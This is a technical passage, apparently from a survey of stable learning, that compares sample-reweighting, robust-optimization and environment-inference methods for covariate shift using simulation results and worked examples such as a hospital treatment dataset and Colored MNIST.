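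In the example with S and V, the correlation between S and V is zero, but the correlation between cos S and V is about −0.86. A method that compares cosines of the covariates can therefore detect a dependence that DWR misses. StableNet still compares features only in pairs, so it would miss the dependence in the example where V usually equals S₁S₂.

Learning a weight for every image at once would take too much memory, and networks train on small batches in any case. StableNet therefore keeps a summary of earlier batches and processes each new batch as follows:

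1. Compute the features of the images in the batch.
2. Append k saved groups of features and weights, each the size of one batch.
3. Adjust the weights of the new images to reduce the dependence in the combined set, leaving the saved weights fixed.
4. Update the network using the weighted loss on the new images.
5. Replace each saved group with α times its old value plus 1 − α times the new batch.

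Groups with a large α retain information for longer. Once training ends, the network makes predictions without any weights.

The saved groups are only a rough record of the data, because each saved row is an average over many unrelated images. With α = 0.9 and a network that no longer changes, a saved row would have about 23% of the standard deviation of a real image's features. The weights can reduce dependence but are unlikely to eliminate it, because there are far more pairs of features than weights in a batch. ResNet-18, which Zhang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, produces 512 features and so has 130,816 pairs.

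The zero-coefficient proof only loosely supports StableNet. The proof assumes a fixed set of covariates, but StableNet's features change during training and may mix the object with its background. A flexible network may also fit every training image almost perfectly whatever the sample weights are. In that case, the sample weights affect the result only by changing how training proceeds, which the proof does not cover.

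### Tests on simulated data

Simulations can show whether these methods remove V, because the researcher knows which variables are unstable. The usual design generates S and V separately and then creates environments through biased selection. In the DWR experiments, Kuang and colleagues write f(S) for the part of the outcome that S determines and keep each sample with probability

|r|^(−5D), where D = |f(S) − sign(r)V|.

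The bias rate r lies between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1. Selection favours samples in which V is close to f(S) when r is positive and close to −f(S) when r is negative. At r = 1.7, a sample has a 77% chance of being kept if the gap D is 0.1 and a 7% chance if it is 1. Selection depends only on the covariates, so P(Y | X) stays the same and the environments differ only by a covariate shift.

The outcome in this test is a linear function of five stable variables plus the product S₁S₂S₃, which the linear model leaves out. Five other covariates are unstable, and selection makes one of them correlate with f(S). The table's results use 2,000 training samples. Coefficient error is the total absolute error in the coefficients of the unstable variables, and the other columns show results in test environments with bias rates from −3 to 3.

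| Training bias rate | Method | Coefficient error for V | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Least squares | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.058 |
| 1.5 | DWR | 0.052 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 1.7 | Least squares | 0.332 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| 1.7 | DWR | 0.077 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 | Least squares | 0.441 | 0.568 | 0.144 |
| 2.0 | DWR | 0.119 | 0.476 | 0.008 |

Least squares got worse as the training bias increased, while DWR's average error hardly changed. The lasso and ridge regression did slightly worse than least squares. DWR did worse than these methods in test environments with bias rates above 1.3, which resemble the training data, and much better when the correlation reversed. With more covariates, DWR was less successful at removing V but still improved the predictions. With 40 covariates and a training bias rate of 1.5, DWR's coefficient error for V was 0.606, compared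 with 0.661 for least squares. Its average error was 0.490, compared with 0.532, and its stability error was 0.073, compared with 0.138.

This design is easier for DWR than the example with S and V. Selection makes V depend on all of f(S), including its linear part, so removing the correlation between V and each stable variable also removes much of that dependence. Kuang and colleagues find that weighting also reduces the correlation between V and the missing term in their data, but they do not prove that it always does.

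In one of the earlier simulations of global balancing, Kuang and colleagues make selection depend on the outcome by keeping a sample with probability r if V = Y and 1 − r otherwise. At r = 0.85, a sample whose stable variables imply a 50% chance of Y = 1 has an 85% chance after selection if V = 1. P(Y | X) has changed, so this isn't a covariate shift, and they acknowledge that it violates their assumption. Their method was still more stable than logistic regression, as it was in a second simulation where selection depended only on the covariates. The first result is encouraging evidence of robustness, but the theory doesn't explain it.

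#### SRDO as correlation rises

Shen and colleagues compared SRDO with least squares on 1,000 training samples with ten covariates in correlated pairs, then varied the correlation in the test data. The table gives the average error over the test environments, with the stability error in brackets.

| Correlation in training | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
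| 0.7 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |

The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 1. At a correlation of 0.9, SRDO removed roughly half of the error above that level. This fits the argument that collinearity makes misspecification worse and that reweighting repairs it.

However, the result is hard to reconcile with the simulation as Shen and colleagues describe it. Their misspecification term is linear in the covariates, so weights that depend only on the covariates do not change the coefficients the regression converges to. Yet SRDO reduced the total coefficient error from 2.964 to 2.544. The description may omit a detail of the simulation or the fitting procedure. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence for the mechanism.

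#### Ranking the variables

Xu and colleagues run a simulation with five stable and five unstable covariates and 10,000 samples in each training set. They use the weighted regression only to rank variables by coefficient size, and a neural network makes the predictions. This suits the theory better because the network can fit curves that the linear regression misses. The selection rule is a stricter version of the one in the DWR experiments.

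Xu and colleagues compared SRDO and the two-step version of DWR with eight other ways of selecting variables, including random forests, XGBoost, the lasso and mutual information. The two reweighting methods were best at finding the stable variables, and the networks trained on their top five variables had the lowest average and stability errors. All eight SRDO rankings they list, covering four bias rates and two kinds of outcome, place every stable variable above every unstable one.

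All the methods became less accurate at finding the stable variables as the training bias increased. DWR failed under strong bias when a random neural network generated part of the outcome, while SRDO did much better. But DWR performed well when the nonlinear part was a product of three variables. We would expect this pattern if linear decorrelation only approximates independence.

Two features of the design favour the reweighting methods. Every stable variable has a linear effect on the outcome, so the test contains no pure interactions or symmetric U-shaped effects that would get a coefficient of zero. Xu and colleagues also keep exactly five variables because they know five are stable, whereas an analyst with real data would have to decide where in the ranking to stop.

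## The sample-size cost of reweighting and ways to reduce it

The proof that unstable variables get a coefficient of zero assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset, uneven weights make the fitted model depend heavily on a few samples, so its coefficients become noisier. This noise can outweigh the benefit of removing V.

### Effective sample size

Suppose an analyst estimates an average from n samples with noise variance σ² and gives sample i the weight w_i. The variance of the estimate is σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An equally weighted average of m samples has variance σ²/m, so the weighted data are as precise as

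n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

equally weighted samples. This is the effective sample size. If the weights average one, it equals n/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight. Since E[w²] is one plus the variance of the weights, any unevenness makes the effective sample smaller.

In the earlier 90/10 mixture, where the relation between S and V reverses in a tenth of the samples, someone who could see the two hidden groups would balance them with weights of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. The average squared weight is then 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, which reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the original, or 360 out of 1,000, and raises standard errors by two thirds. The hospital weights of 5/9 and 5 reduce the effective sample size by the same proportion.

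In this example, reweighting reduces the error more than the smaller effective sample size increases it. Balancing the groups brings the coefficient of V to zero and lowers the average error over the two environments from 0.756 to 0.500, excluding the noise in Y. With a noise variance of 1, noise in the three fitted coefficients (including the intercept) then adds about 3/360, or 0.008, to the squared error, compared with 0.003 under equal weights.

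Strong correlations make reweighting much more expensive. If two standard normal covariates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2. If they were independent with the same spread, it would have a variance of 2. The weights therefore have to raise this variance tenfold, and they can do so only by relying on the few samples in which the two covariates are far apart. For normal data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that multiplying a variance by k requires

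E[w²] ≥ 1 + (k − 1)²/2.

With k = 10, the average squared weight is at least 41.5, so the effective sample size is at most 2.4% of the actual sample. At a correlation of 0.5, k is 2 and the limit rises to 67%. Weights that also narrow the spread of the covariates can keep the effective sample larger, but slopes are harder to estimate from a narrow range of inputs.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

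Shen and colleagues combine the benefit and the cost in one bound. Let δ be the largest size of the term that the linear model leaves out, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and γ̃² the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. For large n, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

δ/γ̃ + √(E[w²]/n) · σ/γ̃.

The first term is the earlier bias bound with γ̃ in place of γ, and reweighting reduces it. The second term is the square root of the variance and grows with √E[w²]. Only the second term shrinks as the sample grows, so reweighting is most useful in large samples.

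When the noise variance is the same everywhere, reweighting cannot reduce the noise in the coefficients, even though γ̃ also appears in the second term of the bound. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares then has the least noise in every coefficient among all weighted fits whose weights depend only on the covariates, so reweighting can help only by reducing bias.

An algorithm also has to learn the weights, which adds another source of error. Apart from smaller terms, Xu and colleagues bound the squared coefficient error by the sum of two parts:

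- **Error from finite samples:** This part is proportional to the upper limit on the learned weights divided by n. It also grows with the noise, the number of covariates and the misspecification, and it vanishes as n grows.
- **Error from imperfect weights:** This part is proportional to ε², the mean squared difference between the learned weights and the ideal ones. More data reduce it only if they bring the learned weights closer to the ideal.

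Cutting off large weights reduces the first part but can increase the second. For DWR, which removes only linear correlations, the second part may stay large no matter how much data the analyst has.

The theorem also requires ε to be small. With ten standardized covariates and weights that preserve their variances, ε must be below 0.1. This is hard to satisfy when the weights average one and range from 0.556 to 5, as they do even in the simple mixture.

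### Simulation results by sample size

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data in which the stable variables had correlations of 0.9 with one another and the unstable variables had correlations of 0.1. The outcome and the biased selection had the same form as in the earlier DWR experiments. The table shows the average error over the test environments.

| Training samples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO |
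|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.405 |
| 2,000 | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.410 |
| 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.428 |

With 1,000 samples, DWR was much less accurate than least squares, and its error in its worst environment was also higher (0.701 compared with 0.502). With 15,000 samples, DWR was still slightly worse on average, but its error in its worst environment was lower (0.441 compared with 0.461).

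SRDO's average error rose slightly as the sample grew, so a shortage of data can't be its only problem. Poorly estimated weights may explain the increase.

Yu and colleagues measured the effective sample size directly in similar simulations for their paper on sparse variable independence. When the training set was relatively small, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of n.

SRDO benefited more from extra data in the earlier simulations of Shen and colleagues, at a training correlation of 0.9. With 500 samples, its average error was 1.385, compared with 1.382 for least squares, and its coefficients were less accurate. With 10,000 samples, its average error was 1.269, compared with 1.574 for least squares. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor small-sample result to higher variance.

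However, the improvement was not steady, as SRDO's error rose from 1.225 with 1,000 samples to 1.384 with 2,000. These simulations also have the unexplained discrepancy described earlier.

### Decorrelating only some pairs of variables

The zero-coefficient proof requires only that V be independent of all the stable variables jointly, not that every covariate be independent of every other. Weighted least squares then gives V a coefficient of zero even when the stable variables are strongly correlated with one another. With five stable and five unstable variables, only 25 of the 45 pairs contain one of each. Leaving the other 20 pairs correlated can preserve most of the effective sample size if they include the strongest correlations.

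The analyst doesn't know which variables are stable. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) proposes grouping variables by how stable their correlations are across environments and removing correlations only between groups. A correlation that is the same everywhere does little harm, because it will also hold in the test data.

This method needs unlabelled data from several environments. In the hospital example, the analyst would need patient registers from several hospitals, but outcomes from only one. She cannot use the method on a merged file that doesn't record each patient's hospital. The method may also leave in place a correlation that was constant in the environments she has but changes in the next one.

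#### Sparse Variable Independence

Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses only the pooled training data to decide which pairs to spare. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose sample weights that minimize the sum over all pairs of (A_ij × weighted covariance of X_i and X_j)². In the first round every A_ij is one, as in DWR.
2. Fit a weighted model that multiplies each covariate by a gate between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. This gives covariate i a score μ_i, which the method treats as the probability that the covariate is stable.
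3. Set A_ij = 1 − μ_iμ_j, using an average of recent scores.

If two covariates both score 0.9, A_ij is 0.19. The loss squares this factor, so their covariance counts for less than 4% of what it did in the first round. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, it still counts for 83%.

After the last round, SVI keeps the covariates whose scores exceed a threshold and fits an ordinary unweighted model to them. The uneven weights can therefore make SVI select the wrong covariates, but they add no noise to the final fit.

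Selecting variables also makes perfect independence less important. Yu and colleagues prove that the lasso selects exactly the stable variables, with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, if every unstable variable meets a condition. The condition is that the coefficients from regressing the unstable variable on the stable ones add up to less than one in absolute value, after the sign is reversed for each stable variable that has a negative effect on the outcome.

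For example, suppose two uncorrelated stable variables both have positive effects, and V has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The total is 1.2, so the condition fails, and the lasso may use V as a lower-penalty substitute for both. Weights that reduce each correlation to 0.3 lower the total to 0.6, which satisfies the condition even though V is not independent of the stable variables.

The proof also requires V to be uncorrelated with whatever the linear model leaves out. In the example where V follows S² − 1, S and V are uncorrelated, so the total is zero. But the lasso would still use V given enough data.

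In simulations with 1,000 samples and correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables, SVI had an average error of 0.356, compared with 0.435 for least squares and 0.586 for DWR. The error was 0.498 for sparse selection without reweighting and 0.374 for SVI stopped after one round. Most of the gain therefore came from combining selection with reweighting, and repeating the steps added a little more.

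For nonlinear data, Yu and colleagues use SRDO to learn the weights and run the procedure only once, because it is not obvious how to include the factors A_ij in SRDO. With 15,000 samples, this version had an average error of 0.130, compared with 0.221 for an ordinary neural network and 0.244 for SRDO alone.

SVI has no proof of convergence, and an early mistake could persist. If V gets a high score in the first round, A_ij becomes small for V and the stable variables, so later rounds do little to decorrelate them. SVI also leaves in place correlations among the variables it considers stable, without checking whether those correlations change between environments. If they do, a misspecified model can still fail. Yu and colleagues tune the settings on validation data from the training environment, where models that use V tend to score better.

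### Averaging several sets of weights

SAmple Weight Averaging (SAWA) keeps the existing algorithms but runs the weight-learning step ten times from different random starting points. It averages the ten weights for each sample and fits the model once. Yu and colleagues took the idea from bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data. SAWA itself needs no outcomes or domain labels, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

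Averaging makes sense only if the average of several good sets of weights is also good. Yu and colleagues prove this for a stricter version of DWR that requires every weighted mean and covariance to be zero. With the means fixed at zero, each requirement is a linear equation in the weights:

Σ_i w_i x_ij = 0 and Σ_i w_i x_ij x_ik = 0.

If two sets of weights satisfy these equations, so does their average, which means the solutions form a convex set. With p covariates there are p(p + 1)/2 equations, plus one for the average weight. Ten covariates give 56 equations, so a dataset with more than 56 samples has infinitely many solutions if it has any. Ordinary DWR does not fix the means, so its covariances are not linear in the weights and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

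The benefit depends on how much the sets differ. If each has variance v and any two have correlation c, the average of K sets has variance

v[c + (1 − c)/K].

Suppose each set of weights has an average squared weight of 10, so that v is 9 and the effective sample size is 10% of the actual one. Averaging ten sets with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 4.95 and raises the effective sample size to 17%. If the sets were uncorrelated, it would be 53%. But averaging cannot correct an error that all ten sets share, such as a nonlinear dependence that DWR's objective does not measure.

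DWR may not need ten runs to get this benefit. Among all weights that satisfy the equations, the set with the smallest average squared weight has the largest effective sample size, and averaging other solutions cannot produce a larger one. The original DWR includes a penalty on squared weights that favours this solution, whereas the version Yu and colleagues describe minimizes only the covariances.

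The theory for SRDO also does not explain why averaging weights helps in practice. It covers weights learned by minimizing a squared-error loss over functions that are linear in their parameters. Every exact solution then produces the same set of sample weights, so averaging solutions would change nothing. The gain in practice must come from neural networks that learn different sample weights.

In the simulations with correlations of 0.9 among the stable variables, averaging reduced DWR's error from 0.600 to 0.507 with 1,000 samples, which was still worse than least squares at 0.393. With 15,000 samples, averaging reduced DWR's error from 0.391 to 0.375, slightly better than least squares at 0.382. SVI's error fell from 0.376 to 0.359 with 1,000 samples and from 0.409 to 0.340 with 15,000.

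A second simulation had correlations of 0.7 within both groups of variables and stronger selection bias. Least squares had an average error of 0.602 at both sample sizes.

| Method | 1,000 samples, one set | 1,000 samples, ten sets | 2,000 samples, one set | 2,000 samples, ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWR | 0.861 | 0.853 | 0.682 | 0.563 |
| SRDO | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.488 |
| SVI | 0.706 | 0.653 | 0.458 | 0.439 |

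With 1,000 samples, both DWR and SVI did worse than least squares, even after averaging. SVI starts from DWR's weights, which may be why it also did poorly. SRDO did better than least squares with both 1,000 and 2,000 samples, so reweighting can help with as few as 1,000. SVI did best with 2,000 samples.

Averaging had a larger effect on nonlinear data. With 15,000 samples, SRDO's error fell from 0.244 to 0.163, compared with 0.221 for an ordinary neural network. Yu and colleagues found that averaging the weights worked better than averaging the coefficients from separate fits, and that using more than ten sets added little.

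### Flattening the weights

An analyst can also preserve more of the effective sample size by applying only part of the correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) studies this for ordinary importance weighting, where unlabelled test inputs are available. The method raises each density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives ordinary least squares, 1 gives full weighting, and values in between shrink the largest weights.

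Applying the same operation to the weights of 0.556 and 5 in the 90/10 mixture gives the following results. The errors exclude the noise in Y and assume unlimited data.

| Power λ | Effective sample | Coefficient of V | Average error | Stability error | Error on pooled training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.756 | 0.905 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.280 |
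| 1 | 36% | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

A power of 0.5 achieves about three fifths of the reduction in average error but gives up only a fifth of the sample. The best power depends on the sample size, the noise and the misspecification, and the analyst rarely knows these well enough to choose the power in advance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a model for each of several powers and average the fits. They choose each fit's share by a criterion that penalizes variance and predictions far from those of the fully weighted model on the test inputs. They prove that if the model is misspecified, this average is asymptotically as good as the best possible average of the fits. If the model is correctly specified, a version with a growing penalty puts nearly all the weight on fits close to ordinary least squares.

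They tested the method by fitting it to 50 to 200 American birth records from 2016 and predicting birth weights in 2024. Full weighting did worse than least squares at every sample size, and the average did best. But the differences were small. With 200 records, full weighting's mean squared error was only about 0.0001 kg² higher than that of least squares.

An analyst without test inputs could flatten independence weights in the same way but could not use this criterion to choose the power. In the mixture, validating on her pooled data would lead her to choose a power of 0, which has the highest average error over the two environments.

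## Robust optimization and inferred environments as alternatives

Some methods for unlabelled mixtures prepare the model for many test distributions at once or try to reconstruct the missing domain labels, instead of trying to make the covariates independent. Each depends on its own assumption, and several can fail when the outcome is noisy.

### Preparing for the worst subgroup

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst expected loss over a set U of distributions, called the uncertainty set:

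min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)].

The analyst chooses U. If she has group labels, she can build U from the labelled groups, as in group DRO. Without labels, U must cover subgroups she cannot identify.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) defines such a set for covariate shift. It holds P(Y | X) fixed and lets the test population be any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution. This is equivalent to allowing any density ratio w(x) of at most 1/α. The method minimizes the loss under the worst weights in that range, so it doesn't need the correct weights, as ordinary importance weighting does.

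Let R(x) be the model's expected loss at input x. The worst case is the average of R over the share α of inputs where R is highest, which equals

min_η { η + (1/α) E[max(R(X) − η, 0)] }.

At the minimum, η is the cutoff above which inputs fall in the worst share. If the loss is convex, the analyst can find the model and η together in one convex minimization.

In the earlier example of a model that errs on 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones, 80% of the training patients are young. With α at 20%, the worst subgroup consists of all the old patients, and its error is 40%. With α at 50%, the worst subgroup also includes some young patients, and its error is (0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%) / 0.5 = 22%.

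### Why robustness can chase noise

Many DRO methods let the worst subgroup depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. The model above errs on 16% of training patients. The worst 20% of patient records therefore includes every error, for an error rate of 16/20, or 80%. But if age is the only covariate, no group defined by age has an error rate above 40%.

For a classifier with error rate e, this joint version gives a worst-case error rate of e/α, as long as e is below α. Minimizing e/α is the same as minimizing e, so the robust classifier is the one with the lowest training error. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that robust classifiers can be optimal for the training distribution in this way.

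Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem in a regression. The outcome is |X|, with normal noise added only when X is positive, and 15% of the samples have negative X. The model is a line through the origin. ERM with absolute loss gives a slope of 1, with a mean error of 1.00 on the negative side and 0.80 on the positive side. A slope of 0.6 would lower the error on the negative side to 0.80 and raise it on the positive side only to 0.82. Joint DRO instead concentrates on the samples with the largest observed errors, which are mostly noisy points on the positive side that no line could predict.

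R(x) avoids this because it averages over the noise at each input. But the analyst rarely observes several outcomes for the same input, so Duchi and colleagues assume that R changes smoothly, which lets the losses at similar inputs stand in for repeated outcomes. The method becomes joint DRO if the analyst lets R change arbitrarily fast, and ERM if she requires R to be constant.

Under the smoothness assumption, the guaranteed bound on estimation error with d covariates and n samples shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten covariates, halving it could take 2,048 times as much data. In simulations with up to ten covariates, however, the method needed as few as 500 samples to do substantially better than ERM and joint DRO on the worst 5% of inputs. With 50 covariates, it needed more than 1,000 samples to beat both consistently.

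Duchi and colleagues also extend the method to unmeasured confounders. The analyst sets a limit δ on how much a hidden variable can change the expected loss at any given input. A limit of zero gives the covariate-shift version, and a very large one gives joint DRO. The method can then be used when P(Y | X) may change somewhat, but the analyst can't determine the right δ from the data.

### Worst cases the analyst does not fear

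Even the covariate version protects subgroups that may have nothing to do with V. In the earlier 90/10 mixture, a linear model that uses S alone has an error of 0.50 in both environments, but it fits the curve badly when S is far from zero, and its error averages 3.64 over the most extreme tenth of samples. The model that also uses V has an average error of 0.244 in the pooled data, so its error can't average more than 2.44 over any tenth of samples.

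With α at 10%, DRO therefore selects the model with V, although that model's error rises to 1.396 where the relation between S and V reverses. This choice is right for an analyst who fears a population with extreme values of S, but wrong if she expects only the relation between S and V to change.

Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a related problem, over-pessimism. An uncertainty set large enough to contain the real test distribution usually contains many implausible ones too. A classifier trained to guard against all of them may give every class the same probability.

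Their remedy, Stable Adversarial Learning, is to shape the set so that it varies the unstable covariates more than the stable ones. It measures the distance between distributions by the cost of moving samples until one distribution turns into the other. Each covariate has a weight of at least one that multiplies the distance moved. With a weight of 10 on treatment and 1 on income, a change in treatment costs as much as a change ten times as large in income. The algorithm repeats three steps:

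1. Move the training inputs in directions that raise the loss, with a penalty for the weighted distance.
2. Update the model on the moved inputs.
3. Update the covariate weights to reduce the average loss over the training environments plus a multiple of the largest gap between their losses.

The third step needs domain labels, so the method does not solve the problem of latent heterogeneity. Each moved sample also keeps its original outcome, so P(Y | X) can change. Liu, Shen and colleagues consider stable learning limited because it handles only covariate shift.

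Researchers are still working on the shape of the ambiguity set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that an earlier extension of group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed.

### Inferring the environments

Invariant learning looks for a representation Φ(X) of the inputs for which E[Y | Φ(X)] is the same in every environment. With records from both hospitals, the analyst can see that treatment meets this condition but income does not. If the hospital labels are missing, the analyst can try to infer them from the data and then check the same condition.

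#### Heterogeneous Risk Minimization

The method that Liu, Hu and colleagues propose under this name alternates between finding environments and finding invariant covariates:

1. Fit several regressions of the outcome on the covariates currently considered unstable, and assign each sample to a cluster according to which regression predicts it best. In the first round, use all the covariates.
2. Treat the clusters as environments and train a model with a gate between 0 and 1 on each covariate. Penalize open gates, and penalize differences between environments in the gradient of the loss.
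3. Treat the covariates with closed gates as unstable, and return to the first step.

In the 90/10 mixture, a regression of Y on V has a slope of 0.4 in one environment and −0.4 in the other. Clustering could in principle find these two lines. It works better with S removed, because S has the same relation to Y in both environments and so doesn't help separate them.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated samples with ten covariates, 95% from one environment and 5% from another. Selection depended only on the covariates, so this was a covariate shift. At a training bias rate of 1.9, the method had an average error of 0.449 and a stability error of 0.010, compared with 0.510 and 0.108 for ERM. With only one round, its errors were 0.488 and 0.078, so repetition helped. An invariant learner with the true environment labels had errors of 0.456 and 0.015.

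They prove that if either the environments or the invariant covariates are right, a matching optimal solution exists for the other. This doesn't show that the algorithm will find the right answer when it starts with neither. The method also works only on raw covariates, but *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the idea to learned features.

#### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

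Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use the mistakes of an existing model to construct environments. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Hold it fixed and divide the samples into two environments so that its predictions violate invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model with an invariant learner or group DRO on those environments.

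If the reference model uses only a spurious feature, the best division puts the samples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour then predicts the label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, so an invariant learner should learn to ignore it. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for an invariant learner with the original environment labels and 13.8% for ERM.

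EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. Below 10%, shape predicts the label better than colour, so ERM learns shape. EIIL then builds environments in which shape looks unreliable, and it fails on a test where ERM does well.

A good reference model isn't always enough either, because the environments depend on the outcome. The first hospital has equal numbers of rich and poor patients, and a reference model that predicts that the rich survive and the poor die is right for 66% of them. The table shows how treatment relates to survival separately for patients whose outcomes the model predicted correctly and incorrectly.

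| Environment | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 97% | 7% |
| Prediction wrong | 31% | 86% |

Treatment now appears to help in one environment and harm in the other, although the true survival rates are 80% and 40% in both. An invariant learner would therefore discard the stable variable. This does not happen in Colored MNIST, because errors in the colour are independent of the shape and the label, or when the stable variables determine the outcome exactly, as the bird does in Waterbirds. The division can be harmful when outcomes are noisy and covariates are correlated, as in much medical data.

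### Why an unlabelled mixture does not reveal what is invariant

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can identify invariant features from unlabelled mixtures in general. Their example has a label Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two binary features. In the pooled data, X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time and X₂ agrees with it 85% of the time, independently given Y. Two different processes, each with two equally common environments, produce exactly these data:

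| | Agreement of X₁ with Y | Agreement of X₂ with Y | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 75% in both | 80% and 90% | X₁ |
| Process B | 80% and 70% | 85% in both | X₂ |

An algorithm given only the pooled data receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Keeping only X₁ is wrong under process B, and keeping only X₂ is wrong under process A. More data would not help, but domain labels would, because the analyst could then see which agreement rate changes. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to a broad class of distributions by showing that another process with different invariant features can always generate the same pooled data.

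To test this, they built a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the invariant feature and shape is the spurious one. EIIL's test accuracy was 67.2% on the usual version and 17.8% on the new one, while ERM scored 14.5% and 80.1% respectively. An invariant learner with domain labels did well on both, scoring 66.4% and 84.7%. So EIIL succeeded on the usual version because its assumption happened to suit that dataset.

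#### What stable learning assumes instead

P(Y | X) changes between environments under both processes in this example, so neither is a covariate shift. Process A is the construction behind Colored MNIST. Stable learning assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, which excludes both processes.

That assumption is enough to avoid the impossibility result. If P(Y | X) never changes, the pooled data determine it, and therefore determine the minimal stable set. In the example, this set contains both features, because each helps to predict Y when the other is known. But if process A produced the data, a model that uses both features would predict according to X₂ whenever the two disagree, and would fail as ERM does on Colored MNIST. The analyst can't tell from the pooled data whether process A produced them, so she has to base the assumption on her knowledge of how the data arose.

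Lin and colleagues also rely on different assumptions from those of stable learning to identify invariant features. They assume that every feature adds information about Y beyond what the others provide, since variable selection could remove any that do not. In stable learning, V adds nothing once S is known, but this is hard to discover with limited data and a simple model.

#### Additional information about the samples

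Lin and colleagues propose replacing domain labels with other information about each sample, such as its date or location. Their method learns to divide the samples by this information so that the current model violates invariance as much as possible, while training the model to avoid violations. For this to work, the extra information must not help predict the outcome once the invariant features are known, and for every spurious feature, some division must change that feature's relation to the outcome.

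For example, if the two hospitals contributed their records in different years, the year of admission could recover the lost hospital labels. But splitting by year would violate the first condition if treatments also improved over those years. Splitting by outcome also violates it, as does EIIL's free assignment of individual samples to environments.

In a simulation where a spurious feature became less reliable over time, the method used each sample's time and was 85.4% accurate in its worst test environment. An invariant learner given the true environments scored 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. An analyst who has dates or locations should therefore consider using them before relying on errors alone.

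### Training twice

A simpler way to use a model's mistakes is to give more weight to the samples it misclassifies. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains a model by ERM for a limited number of steps and records which training samples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with each of those samples repeated many times.

The first model's training has to stop early because a large network would eventually fit all the training data and leave no errors to record. Early in training, the model tends to misclassify exceptions more than typical samples. On Waterbirds, the recorded errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM did worst. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that JTT can still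 fail if the first model overfits.

JTT and joint DRO both give more weight to samples with high losses, but JTT chooses these samples only once, while joint DRO changes its choice as the model changes. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues updated JTT's list of errors every ten passes through the data, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 86.7% for a fixed list. They do not have a full explanation for the difference.

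Noisy outcomes are also a problem for JTT. Suppose the first model correctly learns that treated patients usually survive and untreated patients usually die. Its errors are the 20% of treated patients who die and the 40% of untreated patients who survive. If each error counts five times, survival in the weighted data is 0.8 / (0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 44% with treatment and 5 × 0.4 / (5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 77% without it. The second model would learn that treatment is harmful. JTT is therefore better suited to tasks such as recognizing birds, where most errors come from the model rather than chance.

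JTT trains without group labels, but Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. ERM, with settings also chosen using validation group labels, reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The labelled set can be small, as 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but labelling it requires knowing which groups matter, and this is unknown under an agnostic shift.

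### Creating environments with random weights

Dividing or weighting samples by their outcomes can change P(Y | X). He, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, avoid this by creating environments from the covariates alone. At each training step, their method:

1. draws several random functions w(x), each positive and averaging one;
2. treats the data under each set of weights as a separate environment;
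3. updates the model to reduce its average loss over these environments, with a penalty for violating invariance and another for using many covariates.

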